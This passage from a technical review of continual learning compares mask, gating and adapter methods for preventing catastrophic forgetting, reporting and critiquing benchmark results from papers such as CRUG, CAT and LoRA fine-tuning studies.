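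SI protects the network's weights but does not affect the prototypes or which one an image is closest to. Its gain therefore shows that at least 10.2 of the 18.6 points by which the network fell short of perfect accuracy on 100 tasks were due to something other than choosing the wrong prototype, most likely changes in the weights. On this benchmark, protecting the subnetworks was a bigger problem than finding the right one.

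The method needs many gating weights. Iyer and colleagues give each unit as many segments as there are tasks, and each prototype has 784 numbers. With 100 tasks and two layers of 2,048 units, that makes about 321 million gating weights, compared with at most 6 million ordinary ones. A design with fewer weights would use the nearest prototype as a task label and look up a random mask.

Tilley and colleagues report that after 50 tasks, LXDG with EWC scored 96.0% and active dendrites with SI scored 94.4%. They copied the second figure from the earlier paper and advise against reading much into the difference. LXDG also stores a sample of images from each task, while active dendrites store a single average per task.

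### Channel gating with a task classifier

Giving each task its own gating function removes the risk of overwriting an old one. In *Conditional Channel Gated Networks for Task-Aware Continual Learning*, Abati, Tomczak and colleagues (2020) attach a small gating module to each convolutional layer for each task. The module has one hidden layer of 16 units. It takes the features entering the convolutional layer and selects which of that layer's filters to apply to each image. The gates are binary and trained with Gumbel-softmax sampling. A penalty on the average share of open filters keeps some free for later tasks.

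Two images from the same task can use different filters. When training on a task ends, Abati and colleagues run the task's validation images through the network, freeze every filter whose gate opened at least once, and reset the others to random values. Later tasks can use the frozen filters but not change them. The earlier task is fully protected only if none of its test images opens a filter that stayed closed on all the validation images.

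With task labels, the method averaged 99.7% on Split MNIST, 97.4% on house numbers and 96.4% on CIFAR-10, each divided into five tasks of two classes. HAT averaged 99.7%, 96.2% and 96.3%. Over five repeated runs, the method led by a full point on house numbers and by at most 0.2 points on the other two, so choosing filters separately for each image made little difference to accuracy, but it did reduce computation. After five CIFAR-10 tasks, processing an image took about 5 million multiplications and additions, compared with 40 million for HAT and 480 million for the ungated network.

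Without task labels, the network can't select one task's modules, so it runs the modules for every task. Each task's modules produce their own features at the last layer. A task classifier with 64 hidden units takes all these features as input and predicts the task, and that task's output head then predicts the class. This takes about 25 million operations on CIFAR-10, a twentieth of the number the ungated network uses.

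All tasks share the task classifier, so forgetting returns there. Abati and colleagues counter it by replaying either stored images or images from a generator trained on each task. The replayed images train only the task classifier, not the class heads. When the replayed images were generated, the classifier was at first trained on real images of the current task and generated images of the old ones, and it apparently learned to tell real from generated. Since all test images were real, it assigned them all to the latest task. Using generated images for the current task as well solved the problem.

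Stored images were far more economical. On CIFAR-10, 33 megabytes of generators gave 70.1% accuracy, while 500 stored images, about 1.5 megabytes, gave 69.9%.

### What a missing label costs

A network without labels can fail because it picks the wrong task or because it misclassifies the image within the right one. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, separate the two for tasks that have no classes in common:

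P(class | image) = P(class | image, task) × P(task | image)

If the network gives the right task a probability of 0.8 and the right class within it 0.95, the right answer gets 0.76. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of 0.22 for the task and 0.05 for the class, or 0.27. As Kim and colleagues point out, the total is low only if both parts are low, so better masks can't make up for poor task inference.

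Abati and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of each part. Choosing the wrong task always leads to the wrong class here, and they report that when the task is identified correctly, accuracy is close to that with task labels. The share of images assigned to the right task is therefore roughly the accuracy without task labels divided by the accuracy with them. The table uses 2,000 stored images.

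| Benchmark | Accuracy with labels (%) | Accuracy without labels (%) | Images assigned to the right task, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.7 | 95.9 | 96 |
| House numbers | 97.4 | 81.0 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 77.5 | 80 |

On CIFAR-10, the network assigns about one image in five to the wrong task, but misclassifies only about one in 28 when given the task, so task inference is clearly the main source of error. Increasing the number of stored images to about 11,000 raised accuracy without task labels to 86.0% on house numbers and 81.3% on CIFAR-10, though that is a lot of stored data for a method whose masks already prevent forgetting.

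Accuracy falls without task labels partly because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two, which is unrelated to masks or forgetting. On house numbers, a network with unlimited replay reached 90.8% without labels, while one trained on all the tasks together reached 97.2% with them. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where van de Ven and colleagues found that joint training scored 78.8% with labels and 49.8% without.

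The loss in accuracy from working without task labels looks much smaller on permuted MNIST. LXDG scored a point lower than XdG, and Wortsman and colleagues, who choose masks by the entropy of the output, came within 1.3 points of separate networks given labels, even with 2,500 tasks. But these tasks are easier to tell apart than tasks made of photographs of cats and dogs, because each permutation makes the digits look completely different.

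#### Why task inference fails

Choosing the mask that gives the most confident prediction is risky on photographs. *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions (2023)* explains that ordinary training makes networks highly confident even on images unlike any they were trained on, so the wrong task's subnetwork can easily give the most confident answer. In that paper, averaging the predictions over several altered versions of the image before measuring confidence significantly improved task prediction.

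Kim and colleagues show that identifying which task an input belongs to is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that don't belong to the data a model was trained on. Each task's subnetwork should therefore learn to reject other tasks' images as well as classify its own. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with HAT's masks. For each task, it trains an extra "other" class on stored images from earlier tasks.

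At test time, Lin and colleagues compare how typical an image is of one task with how typical it is of all the others. To show why, they suppose that one task's data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the other tasks' data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The value 0 is the most typical of the first task, but it is ten times as likely under the others. The value 1 is less typical of the first task but almost certainly comes from it, because it is ten standard deviations from the mean of the others.

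A network can also infer the task with less compute by comparing simple statistics, much as active dendrites compare prototypes. *The Solution for the sequential task continual learning track (2024)*, a competition entry that used Winning SubNetworks, stores the mean and variance of each task's features after the first convolutional layer. For a test image, it applies each mask to that layer alone and picks the task whose stored values are closest to the image's. This should work best when tasks differ in overall appearance.

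How the classes are grouped into tasks also matters. Abati and colleagues expect their task classifier to separate two tasks more easily if one contains cats and dogs and the other cars and trucks than if one contains cats and cars and the other dogs and trucks. They assigned classes to tasks at random, so grouping similar classes together might have given better results.

### Recovering a mask from examples

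No method can infer the task from an image alone if two tasks use the same images but require different answers. Some examples with their answers would identify the task. In *Cortex-Inspired Continual Learning*, McKee, Hazy and colleagues (2026) use such examples to find a mask, both when a task is new and when it returns. They call the method Functional Task Networks.

The network has 1,024 components on a 32 × 32 grid. Each component is a small eight-layer network with a single output, and a mask opens 128 of them. To find a mask, the method goes through these steps:

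1. Set every gate to one half.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on the gates, using a batch of inputs with correct answers. Gates rise where opening a component lowers the error.
3. Average each gate's value with those of its neighbours on the grid, several times.
4. Open the 128 components with the highest values and close the rest.

During training, the weights of the open components learn the task. When the task returns, the same search on a new batch should select the components that already solve it. The search has no trained weights that later tasks could overwrite, but it depends on the components staying intact. A single batch gives a noisy signal for each component, but neighbouring components that learned the same task tend to score highly together, so averaging over neighbours makes the result more repeatable.

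McKee and colleagues tested this on five versions of MNIST with identical images but shuffled labels, so a picture of a three might count as a seven in one task and a one in another. The method averaged 97.6% accuracy, and EWC 25.5%. This is weak evidence about how well EWC prevents forgetting, because EWC received no information about the task, and a network that gives one answer per image can't satisfy five conflicting labellings.

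They also compared masks stored during training with masks recovered afterwards, which distinguishes damage to the subnetworks from failure to find them. The table shows mean accuracy in percent after three synthetic classification tasks, averaged from the paper's task-by-task results. Each search used a single gradient step.

| Averaging over neighbours | Stored masks | Recovered masks |
|---|---|---|
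| None | 87.0 | 52.7 |
| Large neighbourhood, 2 rounds | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Small neighbourhood, 15 rounds | 94.6 | 84.6 |

Without averaging, the subnetworks were mostly intact, but the search failed to find them again. Averaging over a large neighbourhood nearly eliminated the loss from this failure. In its summary of the smoothed versions, the paper attributes more of the loss to overlap between masks, at 4 to 5 points, and 1.1 and 7.3 points to recovery. Both sets of figures show that recovery is the main problem without averaging. With 20 gradient steps on the shuffled labels, the small-neighbourhood version lost only about 0.1 points to recovery, so a longer search may be enough to fix the recovery problem.

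Fixed masks with no overlap averaged 94.9% accuracy on the synthetic tasks, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell 6.1 points from its peak, which closed gates should have prevented. McKee and colleagues trained with AdamW, so momentum and weight decay are likely causes. A shared output bias is another possibility.

The method needs correct answers at test time, which limits where it can be used. A robot that receives feedback on its first few attempts could use that feedback to recover a mask, but a classifier that sees a single unlabelled photograph can't. The examples in a batch must also come from the same task. Lin and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic when an earlier method makes it about test images. The conference version, *Functional Task Networks*, still requires a small labelled batch but applies the search to a pool of adapters in a small language model. Over six tasks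 of rewriting text in different styles, it reduced forgetting, measured as a rise in loss, from 7.37 to 0.07.

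## Running out of units: reuse, recycling and transfer

Freezing a unit protects the task that uses it, but no later task can train that unit. In a network of fixed size, the number of free units can therefore only fall. This shortage is why HAT had trouble with later tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests.

A method can make a network's units last for more tasks in three ways. It can reserve fewer units for each task. It can let a task build on units frozen after earlier tasks, using their outputs without changing them. It can also reset the units a task leaves unused, since training may have made their weights a poor starting point for the next task. The first two save units, while resetting only makes leftover units fully usable again. HAT reserves few units and reuses old ones because its penalty applies only to newly used units. PathNet and Abati and colleagues' channel gating also reset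 leftover units.

### Committing and releasing units

Continually-Recyclable Unit-Gating (CRUG), which Hashemi and colleagues designed for recurrent networks, uses all three remedies. Most of their tasks are dynamical systems, such as a chaotic electronic circuit. The network trains on measurements of the system and must then run on its own for tens of thousands of steps and produce a trajectory that behaves like the real one.

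This is a severe test of forgetting because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. A unit that multiplies its previous value by 0.99 shrinks to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. If later training moves that weight to 1.01, the value grows to 270% instead.

Leaving out external inputs, each unit's next value is

zᵢ(t+1) = aᵢzᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼφ(zⱼ(t)) + hᵢ

where aᵢ is the unit's connection to itself, Wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j and hᵢ is a bias. For half of the units φ sets negative values to zero, and for the other half it changes nothing.

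When a new task begins, every free unit takes part, with its gate almost fully open at 0.96. One free unit for each measured quantity serves as a readout unit for the task and keeps its gate at 1. Gate gᵢ multiplies both aᵢ and hᵢ, and each weight Wᵢⱼ becomes gᵢgⱼWᵢⱼ, so a gate of 0 removes the unit from the computation.

The gates are hard-concrete gates without the random noise, and an L0 penalty pushes them to close. The penalty pushes a gate's trainable parameter about 20 times as hard when the gate reaches zero as it does at the start. This favours closing unneeded gates completely over leaving them half open. But a gate at zero gets no gradient from the task, and without noise it cannot reopen. CRUG therefore phases the penalty in over the first tenth of training, which reduces the risk of closing a useful unit too early.

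At the end of the task, CRUG does the following:

1. It keeps the units whose gates exceed 0.5 and releases the rest.
2. It multiplies the gate values into the stored weights. If two kept units have gates of 0.9 and 0.8 and the weight between them is 0.5, the stored weight becomes 0.36.
3. It freezes every weight and bias that affects a kept unit's next value, and permanently sets the connections from released units into kept ones to zero.
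4. It resets the released units. Each gets a new random self-connection between 0.3 and 0.9, and its other weights and its bias become zero.

Because the weights absorb the gate values, a kept unit with a gate of 0.8 is still scaled by 0.8, not by 1. Thresholding can still hurt performance somewhat, because a unit released with a gate of 0.4 was contributing something and CRUG doesn't retrain the other units to compensate.

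The next task can train connections from kept units into free ones, but not from free units into kept ones. A kept unit therefore receives input only from units that CRUG froze at the same time or earlier, and its behaviour stays the same whatever later tasks add. All the learned systems run side by side in one network, so CRUG needs the task label only to choose which readout units to use. HAT, by contrast, needs its stored masks to silence new units, because they can feed into old ones.

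Doing without masks leaves a new task with fewer trainable weights, because it can't use the connections into old units. CRUG also can't save computation by switching off other tasks' units, unless the current task uses none of their outputs.

### Pruning by activity

Golkar and colleagues' neural pruning method (CLNP) uses the same one-way connections and the same kind of reset, but it chooses which units to keep once training is finished. During training, an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight, pushes units towards inactivity. CLNP then measures the average activity of every free unit, prunes the least active and freezes the rest. It prunes as many as it can while keeping performance within a chosen margin of the unpruned network's.

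The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights the task needs. Suppose the task loss is ½(w − 0.8)², so the best weight is 0.8. Adding a penalty of 0.1·|w| lowers it to 0.7. A gate avoids this because the loss depends on the product g·w, and w can grow to offset a gate slightly below 1. The shrinkage might not matter much in a classifier, but it can change the long-run behaviour of a free-running recurrent network.

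Activity is also an imperfect sign of usefulness. A unit with a large constant output is active, but a bias could replace it. Hashemi and colleagues had to measure the activity of the linear units in their network relative to that of the readout units, because linear units have no natural off state.

### Four systems in 160 units

Hashemi and colleagues trained a 160-unit network on four systems in turn: the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a regular cycle, and the chaotic Lorenz, Rössler and Chua systems. To score a reconstruction, they divided the system's state space into small cells and compared how often the real and generated trajectories visit each one:

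divergence = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is the share of time the real system spends in a cell and q is the model's share. A perfect match scores 0. If the real system splits its time evenly between two cells and the model splits it 90 to 10, the score is 0.51.

The table gives median divergences over ten runs, after training on all four systems. The last column gives the median of each run's worst divergence across the four systems.

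| Method | Van der Pol | Lorenz | Rössler | Chua | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUG | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| All systems trained together | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.37 | 0.90 | 3.37 |
| CLNP | 2.59 | 2.15 | 3.53 | 2.44 | 3.81 |
| Replay of generated data | 0.14 | 0.31 | 4.90 | 0.73 | 7.39 |
| Replay of stored data | 0.04 | 0.21 | 10.11 | 0.82 | 10.11 |
| SI | 0.50 | 14.99 | 15.19 | 14.51 | 15.19 |
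| XdG | 17.70 | 10.39 | 4.66 | 14.65 | 17.70 |
| EWC | diverged | diverged | 15.35 | 1.15 | diverged |

CRUG's lead over replay and joint training comes from the Rössler system. On the other three systems, replay did about as well or better. CLNP forgot nothing, but it learned the systems poorly.

CRUG used a median of 63 units and completed all ten runs. CLNP used a median of 123.5 and completed seven, because three runs ran out of free units. The incomplete runs count as the worst possible result, so CLNP's medians come from the poorer of its completed runs and somewhat understate how well it did when it finished. CRUG used about 16 units per system, so a 160-unit network would have room for roughly ten systems, compared with five under CLNP.

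CRUG's 63-unit result comes from a penalty setting that favours a small network over an accurate one. With weaker penalties, CRUG used 124 units and reached a worst-system divergence of 0.93. This result is easier to compare with CLNP, which also uses 124 units and has a divergence about four times as large.

XdG ran without the weight stabilisation that Masse and colleagues had found it needs on long sequences. With 80% of the units closed, the network learned the systems reasonably well but then forgot the earlier ones. With 90% closed, two systems shared only about 1.5 units on average, and the Van der Pol model still diverged in every run. The 94% rate in the table left each system about nine units besides the readout, too few to learn most of the systems. No gating rate solved both problems, but this result is little evidence about how XdG performs when combined with EWC or SI. The benchmark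 also leaves out HAT, so it doesn't show how CRUG compares with the learned masks it most resembles.

Across different orders of the systems, the worst-system divergence ranged from 1.10 to 2.21, with 61 to 70 units. On a second set of four chaotic systems, CRUG scored 0.77 and CLNP 4.72 over five runs, but CRUG saved hardly any units (98 against 103). Replay of generated data scored 0.61, slightly better than CRUG, though the difference was not statistically significant.

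### Walking patterns and cognitive tasks

Hashemi and colleagues also tested CRUG on real measurements from foot sensors worn by 12 people: three with Parkinson's disease, three with Huntington's disease, three with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and three healthy controls. They treated each person as a separate task. A 1,024-unit network learned all 12 tasks in turn with no measurable forgetting and used 487 units.

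Hashemi and colleagues also trained a separate model on each group of three people. Together, the four group models used 697 units, and their median divergence was 2.92, compared with 2.12 for the joint model. They credit forward transfer for the joint model's lower divergence and its use of fewer units.

The saving in units is doubtful, though. The chosen joint model penalized nonlinear units 1.5 to 2.4 times as strongly as the group models did. When the joint model's penalty was about as weak as that of most group models, it kept 690 to 741 units, which is no saving. Its reconstructions were still better than the group models', so the claim of better reconstruction holds. But there was no joint model without transfer connections, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement transfer explains.

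Nine cognitive tasks provided an easier test. The network had to remember a direction and then respond towards it in one task, and respond in the opposite direction in another. With 120 units, CRUG averaged 99.3% accuracy, CLNP 98.8%, replay of stored data 98.1%, EWC 93.8%, SI 80.7% and XdG 79.1%. CLNP's average excludes the four of its ten runs that ran out of units. CRUG and CLNP had a separate readout for each task, while the other methods used one readout for all tasks, which probably widened the gap.

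CRUG used about 30% of capacity on these tasks according to the paper's main text, but 58.4% according to its detailed results. The corresponding figures for CLNP are about 80% and 94.2%. CRUG used less than CLNP in both sets of figures, but the size of the difference is unclear.

### When old units help

Hashemi and colleagues ran CRUG with and without the connections from old units to new ones to test whether those connections are useful. They tried 40 penalty settings for each type of regularised connection, with ten runs per setting, and compared the best accuracy at each network size.

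On the original four systems, the connections brought no clear benefit. The researchers then built a second sequence from four versions of the Lorenz system, which have the same equations but move in visibly different ways because one parameter differs. In this sequence, every model with transfer connections gave a better trade-off between accuracy and number of units than the model without them. Consistent with this, the trained connections from old units were significantly stronger, relative to the weights among a task's own units, in the Lorenz sequence than in the original one.

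Reuse is narrower here than in image networks, where an old filter responds to the new task's images and an edge detector can be useful for almost any of them. In these free-running models, an old unit receives no input from the new system and keeps producing the dynamics it learned for the old one. The regular oscillation of a Van der Pol oscillator is little help in modelling a new chaotic system. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know what transfers between the Lorenz systems.

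The experiments varied the transfer connections but not the reset, so they don't show how much recycling contributes on its own. Recycling also never recovers a unit that CRUG has kept, even if later tasks make it redundant. The researchers suggest that a network could replay its own generated trajectories while compressing old subnetworks, but they have not tested this.

### Choosing filters by their contribution

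*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* selects the filters to protect by estimating how much each one adds to accuracy. It uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. A filter's Shapley value is the average rise in accuracy when that filter is switched on, taken over all the orders in which the filters can be switched on. A filter that is switched off outputs its average value instead of zero, so later layers still receive a signal of normal size.

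Suppose a network has two filters that do the same job. Accuracy is 50% with neither and 80% with either one or both. Removing one filter at a time would make both look worthless, because accuracy would stay at 80%. Whichever filter is added first raises accuracy by 30 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 15 points.

An exact calculation is impractical for a real network. On permuted MNIST, a week on four graphics cards completed only 30% of it. The method therefore samples random orders, skips the early part of each order where the network is still too damaged to work, and concentrates on filters near the cutoff between keeping and releasing. On CIFAR-100, this adds 1.3 minutes per task to the five minutes of training.

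After each task, the method freezes a fixed share of filters, choosing those with the highest values. With task labels, its average accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks was 79.8%, compared with 64.0% for Winning SubNetworks. On ImageNet, it reached 57.8% compared with 48.7% for Winning SubNetworks when there were ten tasks, and 40.2% compared with 35.4% when there were 50. Neither method showed any forgetting.

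The comparison with Winning SubNetworks doesn't isolate the effect of Shapley values, although the paper treats it as if it does. Winning SubNetworks chooses individual weights and learns its masks along with them, while the Shapley method chooses whole filters after training. A fairer test would compare the Shapley method with an otherwise identical version that chooses filters by activity or at random.

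Among the paper's failed attempts, barring new tasks from reusing frozen filters made results much worse, and letting 1% to 5% of the frozen weights change also caused large drops. The paper gives no figures for either. AdaHAT also lets frozen weights change and improved accuracy overall, but it scaled their updates down to a hundred-thousandth or less, so the size of the changes may matter more than the number of weights changed.

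Without task labels, the protection was of limited use. Accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks fell from 90.0% to 33.5% by the end of the sequence, partly because the model had to choose among 100 classes instead of ten. The task-by-task results imply an average drop of about 30 percentage points on earlier tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero backward transfer that the paper reports for the same experiment.

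### Protecting only what a new task would harm

Backward transfer is the effect that later training has on earlier tasks. It is negative when the network forgets and positive when new data improves an old skill. If a method freezes everything an old task uses, backward transfer is exactly zero, so later tasks can't refine a rough feature that was learned from a few examples. This applies to PackNet, Winning SubNetworks, ternary feature masks, CRUG, CLNP and the Shapley method. Piggyback and SupSup also have zero backward transfer, because they never change their weights and keep each task's mask separate.

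Replay, weight stabilisation and SPG's partial protection let old features improve but risk damaging them. Ke, Liu and Huang (2021), in *Continual Learning of a Mixed Sequence of Similar and Dissimilar Tasks*, tried to limit that risk by making protection depend on task similarity. Their method, CAT, learns a mask for each task, as HAT does. When a new task arrives, CAT blocks training on units used by any dissimilar earlier task but lets units used only by similar ones change.

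To decide whether an earlier task is similar, CAT freezes that task's subnetwork and trains a new output layer on top of it, using data from the new task. It then trains a separate network, half the size, on the new task from scratch. If the frozen subnetwork gives higher validation accuracy than the separate network, CAT treats the earlier task as similar. CAT then adds an attention module for the new task, which learns how much weight to give the outputs of each similar task's subnetwork.

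Ke and colleagues mixed similar and dissimilar tasks in random order. Each dissimilar task had different classes, taken from CIFAR-100 or a set of handwritten characters. The similar tasks were handwriting and smile tasks like those Konishi and colleagues used, with ten writers or ten celebrities. The table gives mean final accuracy in percent for a network with two fully connected layers.

| Sequence | Dissimilar: separate networks | Dissimilar: HAT | Dissimilar: CAT | Similar: separate networks | Similar: HAT | Similar: CAT |
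|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 character tasks, 10 writers | 94.4 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 61.3 |
| 20 character tasks, 10 writers | 97.1 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 53.1 | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 tasks, 10 celebrities | 58.6 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, 10 celebrities | 70.6 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 71.6 |

CAT beat HAT by about 9 to 12 points on the similar tasks and trailed it by 0.5 to 2 points on the dissimilar ones. HAT did no better than separate networks on similar tasks, except for a negligible lead in the first row. Full protection did far more harm than good on tasks as similar as the celebrity ones. With a convolutional network and 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, HAT scored 60.0% on the celebrity tasks, compared with 74.6% for a network with no protection and 77.3% for CAT.

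Most of CAT's gain was forward transfer. When the network first learned a similar task, its accuracy was 5 to 9 points above that of a separate network. Later training added 0.3 to 3.8 points. The largest of these backward gains comes from a test set of 110 photographs, where 3.8 points is about four photographs, so the evidence that old tasks improved is thin. Konishi and colleagues also found backward gains with SPG, which gives the result some support.

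The similarity test is essential to the method. When Ke and colleagues treated every earlier task as similar but kept the attention module, overall accuracy fell to between 19% and 36%. The attention module added 0.2 to 2.8 points. The test also requires a lot of extra training, because each new task needs another network trained from scratch and an output layer for every earlier task. A sequence of 20 tasks needs 190 of these output layers.

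The test also doesn't measure whether old features are safe to change. It checks whether they help the new task, but CAT then lets the new task change them, which could help or hurt the old task. General-purpose edge detectors could pass the test for almost any pair of image tasks, and retraining them could still hurt the task that learned them. This may be why CAT falls behind HAT on dissimilar tasks. A safer rule would use the test only to decide which old features a new task may read, and would check the effect on old tasks before changing those features. That check needs some of the old data, which most gating methods are designed to do without.

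## Gates and adapters on frozen pretrained networks

Freezing a pretrained network, as Piggyback does, keeps training on later tasks from overwriting its features. Later training can only select or rescale those features with gates, or add to them with an adapter, which is a small trainable module inserted into the network.

With the pretrained weights frozen, tasks interfere through the parts they still share and train, such as the output layer, a common adapter or the network that computes the gates. If the network adds up the outputs of all tasks' adapters, a new adapter also disturbs old tasks, even though no old weights are overwritten.

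### How much freezing does by itself

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common kind of adapter. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, BA. For a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT, a pretrained language network, on four text-classification tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 points when every weight was trained and 0.6 points with plain LoRA. In another test, forgetting dropped markedly once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. Training only the classifier also caused little forgetting, so freezing seems to matter more than the low-rank form of LoRA's updates.

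But the LoRA network may have forgotten little because it learned little. Adding the forgetting back to final accuracy gives an average of about 60% for LoRA just after it learned each task, compared with about 79% for full fine-tuning. Always giving the most common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but here both used the same one. Final accuracy averaged 59.5% for LoRA, 64.5% for full fine-tuning, and 67.0% for the best EWC setting, even though that setting forgot 15.5 points.

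### Rescaling channels for activity recognition

Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) combined a frozen backbone with real-valued gates in *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*. Their network identifies activities such as walking and sitting from body-worn motion sensors. Each new person is a new task with the same activities, and the network isn't told who is wearing the sensors.

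The backbone is a convolutional network with about 7.4 million parameters, pretrained on phone and watch data from 51 people. A gating module follows each of its four stacks of layers. For channel c, with features U_c over time, the module computes

z_c = average of U_c over time

g = σ(W₂ · max(0, W₁z))

H_c = g_c · U_c

In a stack with 512 channels, W₁ reduces the 512 averages to 64 numbers, and W₂ turns these into 512 gates between 0 and 1. The gating weights and the output layer are shared by all and together make up 2.5% of the parameters that full training would change.

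#### The bounded-scaling argument

Suppose a feature has the value 4 and its gate moves from 0.9 to 0.6 while the network learns a new person. The gated feature falls from 3.6 to 2.4, a change of 1.2, or 0.3 × 4. In general, for a fixed feature map U,

size of the change in H ≤ (largest change in any gate) × size of U

Since gates stay between 0 and 1, the change is always smaller than U. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues then bound the change in the output scores by adding a term for changes in the output layer. A prediction is safe if no score moves by more than half the right class's lead over the runner-up.

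This guarantee is weak because a gate can move from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which switches a feature from off to on, and nothing bounds the changes in the shared output layer. The argument also requires U to stay fixed, which is true only at the first gate, because every later stack receives features that earlier gates have rescaled.

Scaling may not be enough to adapt a network to a new person. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues compared average features for the same activities across pairs of people. The same channel had a mean correlation of 0.78 between two people, while different channels had a mean correlation near zero. This supports the idea that people differ mainly channel by channel, but a correlation of 0.78 means that rescaling and shifting a channel still leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

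#### Freezing or gating?

The ablation covers four datasets. PAMAP2, the main one, has eight people and 12 activities. All results are percentages averaged over ten random orders of the people.

| Backbone | Gates | PAMAP2, final accuracy | PAMAP2, forgetting | PAMAP2, accuracy just after learning | DSA, final | UCI-HAR, final | RealWorld, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | no | 56.7 | 39.7 | 96.5 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 51.4 |
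| Trainable | yes | 64.9 | 31.3 | 96.2 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 56.3 |
| Frozen | no | 76.5 | 17.5 | 93.9 | 75.7 | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| Frozen | yes | 77.7 | 16.2 | 93.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 65.6 |

On PAMAP2, freezing and gating together add 21.0 points, and freezing contributes more whichever is applied first. Freezing adds 19.8 points if applied first, with the gates then adding 1.2, while the gates add 8.2 if applied first, with freezing then adding 12.8. Averaged over the four datasets, freezing the ungated network adds 11.1 points, and adding gates to the frozen network adds another 1.4.

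The 1.2-point gain on PAMAP2 is smaller than the standard deviation across task orders, which is 4.0 points without gates and 2.5 with them. Only the 3-point gain on DSA is clear. Gates made the frozen network less sensitive to task order on all four datasets. The paper credits them with restoring the ability to adapt that freezing removes, but accuracy just after learning didn't rise on PAMAP2.

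On DSA, using one, two or three gating modules gave 70.5% to 71.9% accuracy, below the 75.7% of the frozen network without gates. Only using all four improved on it. The form of the gates still seems to matter. Inserting one, two or three ordinary trainable layers after the frozen backbone lowered PAMAP2 accuracy to 74.2%, 72.1% and 70.1%, respectively. These layers learned each new person slightly better than the gates did but forgot more.

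Much of the remaining forgetting probably comes from the output layer. One variant gave each person separate gates and used the person's identity to select them at test time. Later training couldn't overwrite those gates, yet forgetting on PAMAP2 fell only from 16.2 to 12.3 points, and accuracy rose only to 78.9%.

### TauGate: a threshold and a gain for each neuron

TauGate, which Ghasemlou (2026), in *Dopamine*, proposes, gives every unit in a frozen network a trainable threshold τ and gain γ. If the unit's input sum is z, its output is

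h = γ · max(0, z) · σ(s(z − τ))

where s sets how sharply the gate opens. With τ = 1, γ = 1.2 and s = 5, an input sum of 2 gives a gate of 0.993 and an output of 2.38. An input sum of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.076 and an output of only 0.05. The threshold thus suppresses weak responses, and the gain rescales the rest. At test time, a hard step can replace the sigmoid, which makes the gate binary while the gain stays real-valued.

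Ghasemlou trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on a mixture of upright MNIST digits and digits rotated by 45 degrees. He then froze it and adapted it to the rotated digits for one epoch. The table shows accuracy in percent on both kinds of digit after adaptation. He ran each method only three times.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Upright digits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
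| Frozen network | 0 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Thresholds only | 256 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Gains only | 256 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| TauGate | 512 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Biases only | 266 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10,448 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 118,282 | 78.3 | 88.7 |

LoRA was 1.4 points more accurate than TauGate on the rotated digits but trained 20 times as many parameters. All of TauGate's improvement comes from its gains, and retraining the existing biases instead works just as well.

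Ghasemlou's results show little sign that the method switches the network into a different mode, which is how he describes it. Accuracy rose as much on upright digits as on rotated ones, so the adaptation probably made up for the short initial training of only two epochs. He also compared the units that were strongly active after adapting to upright digits with those that were strongly active after adapting to rotated digits. The two sets were identical in the first hidden layer and had an overlap of 0.83 in the second, where 1 means identical.

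The experiment used one set of TauGate thresholds and gains for both kinds of digit, so it needed no task label. A network that stored several sets would need a label or some other way to choose between them.

### Unit masks inside a shared adapter

*Adapting BERT for Continual Learning of a Sequence of Aspect Sentiment Classification* (Ke, Xu and Liu, 2021) describes B-CL, a method that puts masks inside the adapters of a frozen language model. B-CL freezes BERT's original weights and adds two small modules to each layer. All tasks share these modules. Each module contains a two-layer network with 2,000 units per layer, and HAT's masks select and protect these units for each task.

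The other part of the module shares knowledge between tasks. It holds a small network for each task and combines their outputs, giving more weight to tasks whose features agree. *Achieving Forgetting Prevention and Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version, CTR, which compares each earlier task with the current one and uses a binary gate to pass or block the earlier task's features. Both B-CL and CTR need the task's identity at test time.

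The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random task orders. In the first task sequence, the model identifies what reviewers think of particular features of 19 products. In the next two, it judges whether whole reviews of ten kinds of product are positive, with 200 training reviews per task in one sequence and 5,000 in the other. The last sequence has ten tasks, and in each the model distinguishes between two newsgroup topics.

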